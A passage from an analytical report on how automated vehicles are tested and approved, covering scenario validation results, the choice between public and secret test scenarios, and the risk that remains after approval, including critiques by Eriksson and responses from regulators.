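In the red-light violation with the short amber phase, the car was travelling at 50 km/h and was 45 m from the line when the light turned amber. It could cover only 42 m in the three seconds before the light turned red, but it could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 m/s² after a half-second delay. The researchers traced the fault to software tuned for five seconds of amber. A manufacturer could easily overlook this fault if its ODD specified "urban junctions with traffic lights" without the duration of the amber phase.

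Speeds in simulation and on the track differed by less than 2 km/h when the critical events began. Stopping positions differed more in the two scenarios with other vehicles, by 2.1 and 3.7 m. Some of that difference came from events starting at slightly different times, and some from a vehicle model that underestimated deceleration by about 1 m/s² during hard braking at low speed. The 3.7 m difference would matter to an assessor because the other vehicle in that test was only 10 m away.

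The researchers nevertheless regarded all five scenarios as successfully validated. They considered the collision minor and unavoidable because the other vehicle pulled out late and could have been about to turn. But the car avoided a collision in three of the four test runs of this scenario, so it is hard to accept that the collision was unavoidable without further evidence. A competent-driver model for junctions would have provided an independent criterion for judging this.

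The selection of track tests raises a similar doubt. The researchers generally chose the cases with the most abrupt changes in acceleration, a measure of discomfort. They left out the two-second delay, which led to a red-light violation, because the comfort analysis did not cover that violation. An authority concerned with safety would probably have asked for that case first. The SUNRISE process made these choices visible, but it still allowed the same team to select the scenarios, set several of the pass marks and judge the results.

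### Public lists and manufacturers' own scenarios

A fixed public list would have removed some of that freedom. If every car has to stop for the same obstacle on the same ramp, an authority can compare manufacturers, and a small company knows what to prepare for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in January 2024 UN delegates discussed a common scenario catalogue and ways to coordinate existing libraries.

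Developers can tune a system to a published list of scenarios, and a neural network can learn the test scene itself. Suppose a car passes every published approach to a traffic jam but fails 5% of slightly different ones. If the technical service draws 60 unpublished variants at random, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the car fails only one variant in 1,000, the chance falls to 6%. Testing secret variants therefore guards well against crude tuning but is unlikely to reveal rare failures.

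Manufacturers know their own sensors and can look for failures that a general list of scenarios would miss, such as a surface that causes errors in one type of lidar. However, they also have a commercial reason not to search thoroughly. Authorities may lack the expertise to assess their choice of scenarios, and the results are difficult to compare between manufacturers.

The most convincing arrangement is to publish the scenario classes, let an independent body choose the parameter values, and require the manufacturer to add scenarios that test the weaknesses of its own design. UN Regulation 157 does the first two for a narrow function. The parking rules nearly achieve all three, provided authorities use their power to demand additional tests. How well the global rules work depends largely on how thoroughly assessors examine a manufacturer's choices and how many confirmatory tests they run.

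### Uncertainty after approval

Even a demanding authority approves a vehicle before anyone knows its accident rate. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the EU regulation on this ground. Legal scholarship on technology often treats algorithms as opaque because companies keep them secret or people cannot understand how they work. Eriksson adds a third reason, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a system interacts with an open environment, so no laboratory can fully inspect it.

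He finds that the regulation responds by limiting the ODD, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its mechanisms, and moving part of the examination to public roads and the period after sale. In his view, this erases the boundary between testing and use. The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and members of the public become subjects of an ongoing experiment.

The European Commission argues that automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers also have to document their safety management and report data from vehicles in use. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2022) defends scenarios because they address a system's performance regardless of its design or technology. Rules about particular components would soon be out of date. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the global rules, insists that the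 rules do not compromise safety.

Eriksson is right that approval leaves the uncertainty unresolved, as the PEGASUS partners conceded in 2019. Keeping the cars off the road would not resolve it either, because no feasible amount of testing can measure such a low accident rate. His criticism is stronger on who bears the risk, because pedestrians are exposed to it without choosing to be, unlike buyers and passengers.

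Limiting the number of vehicles reduces that risk but also slows learning. If 1,500 vehicles each run for 3,000 hours a year, a total of 4.5 million hours, a system that meets the EU's indicative target would cause a death about every two years. One that is five times as dangerous would cause about two a year, but would still have roughly a one in ten chance of causing none in its first year. Authorities that wait for deaths would therefore notice a bad system late. Reports of near-accidents and other critical occurrences can reveal it sooner if manufacturers detect these events reliably, but authorities must also be prepared to restrict or withdraw an approval because of them.
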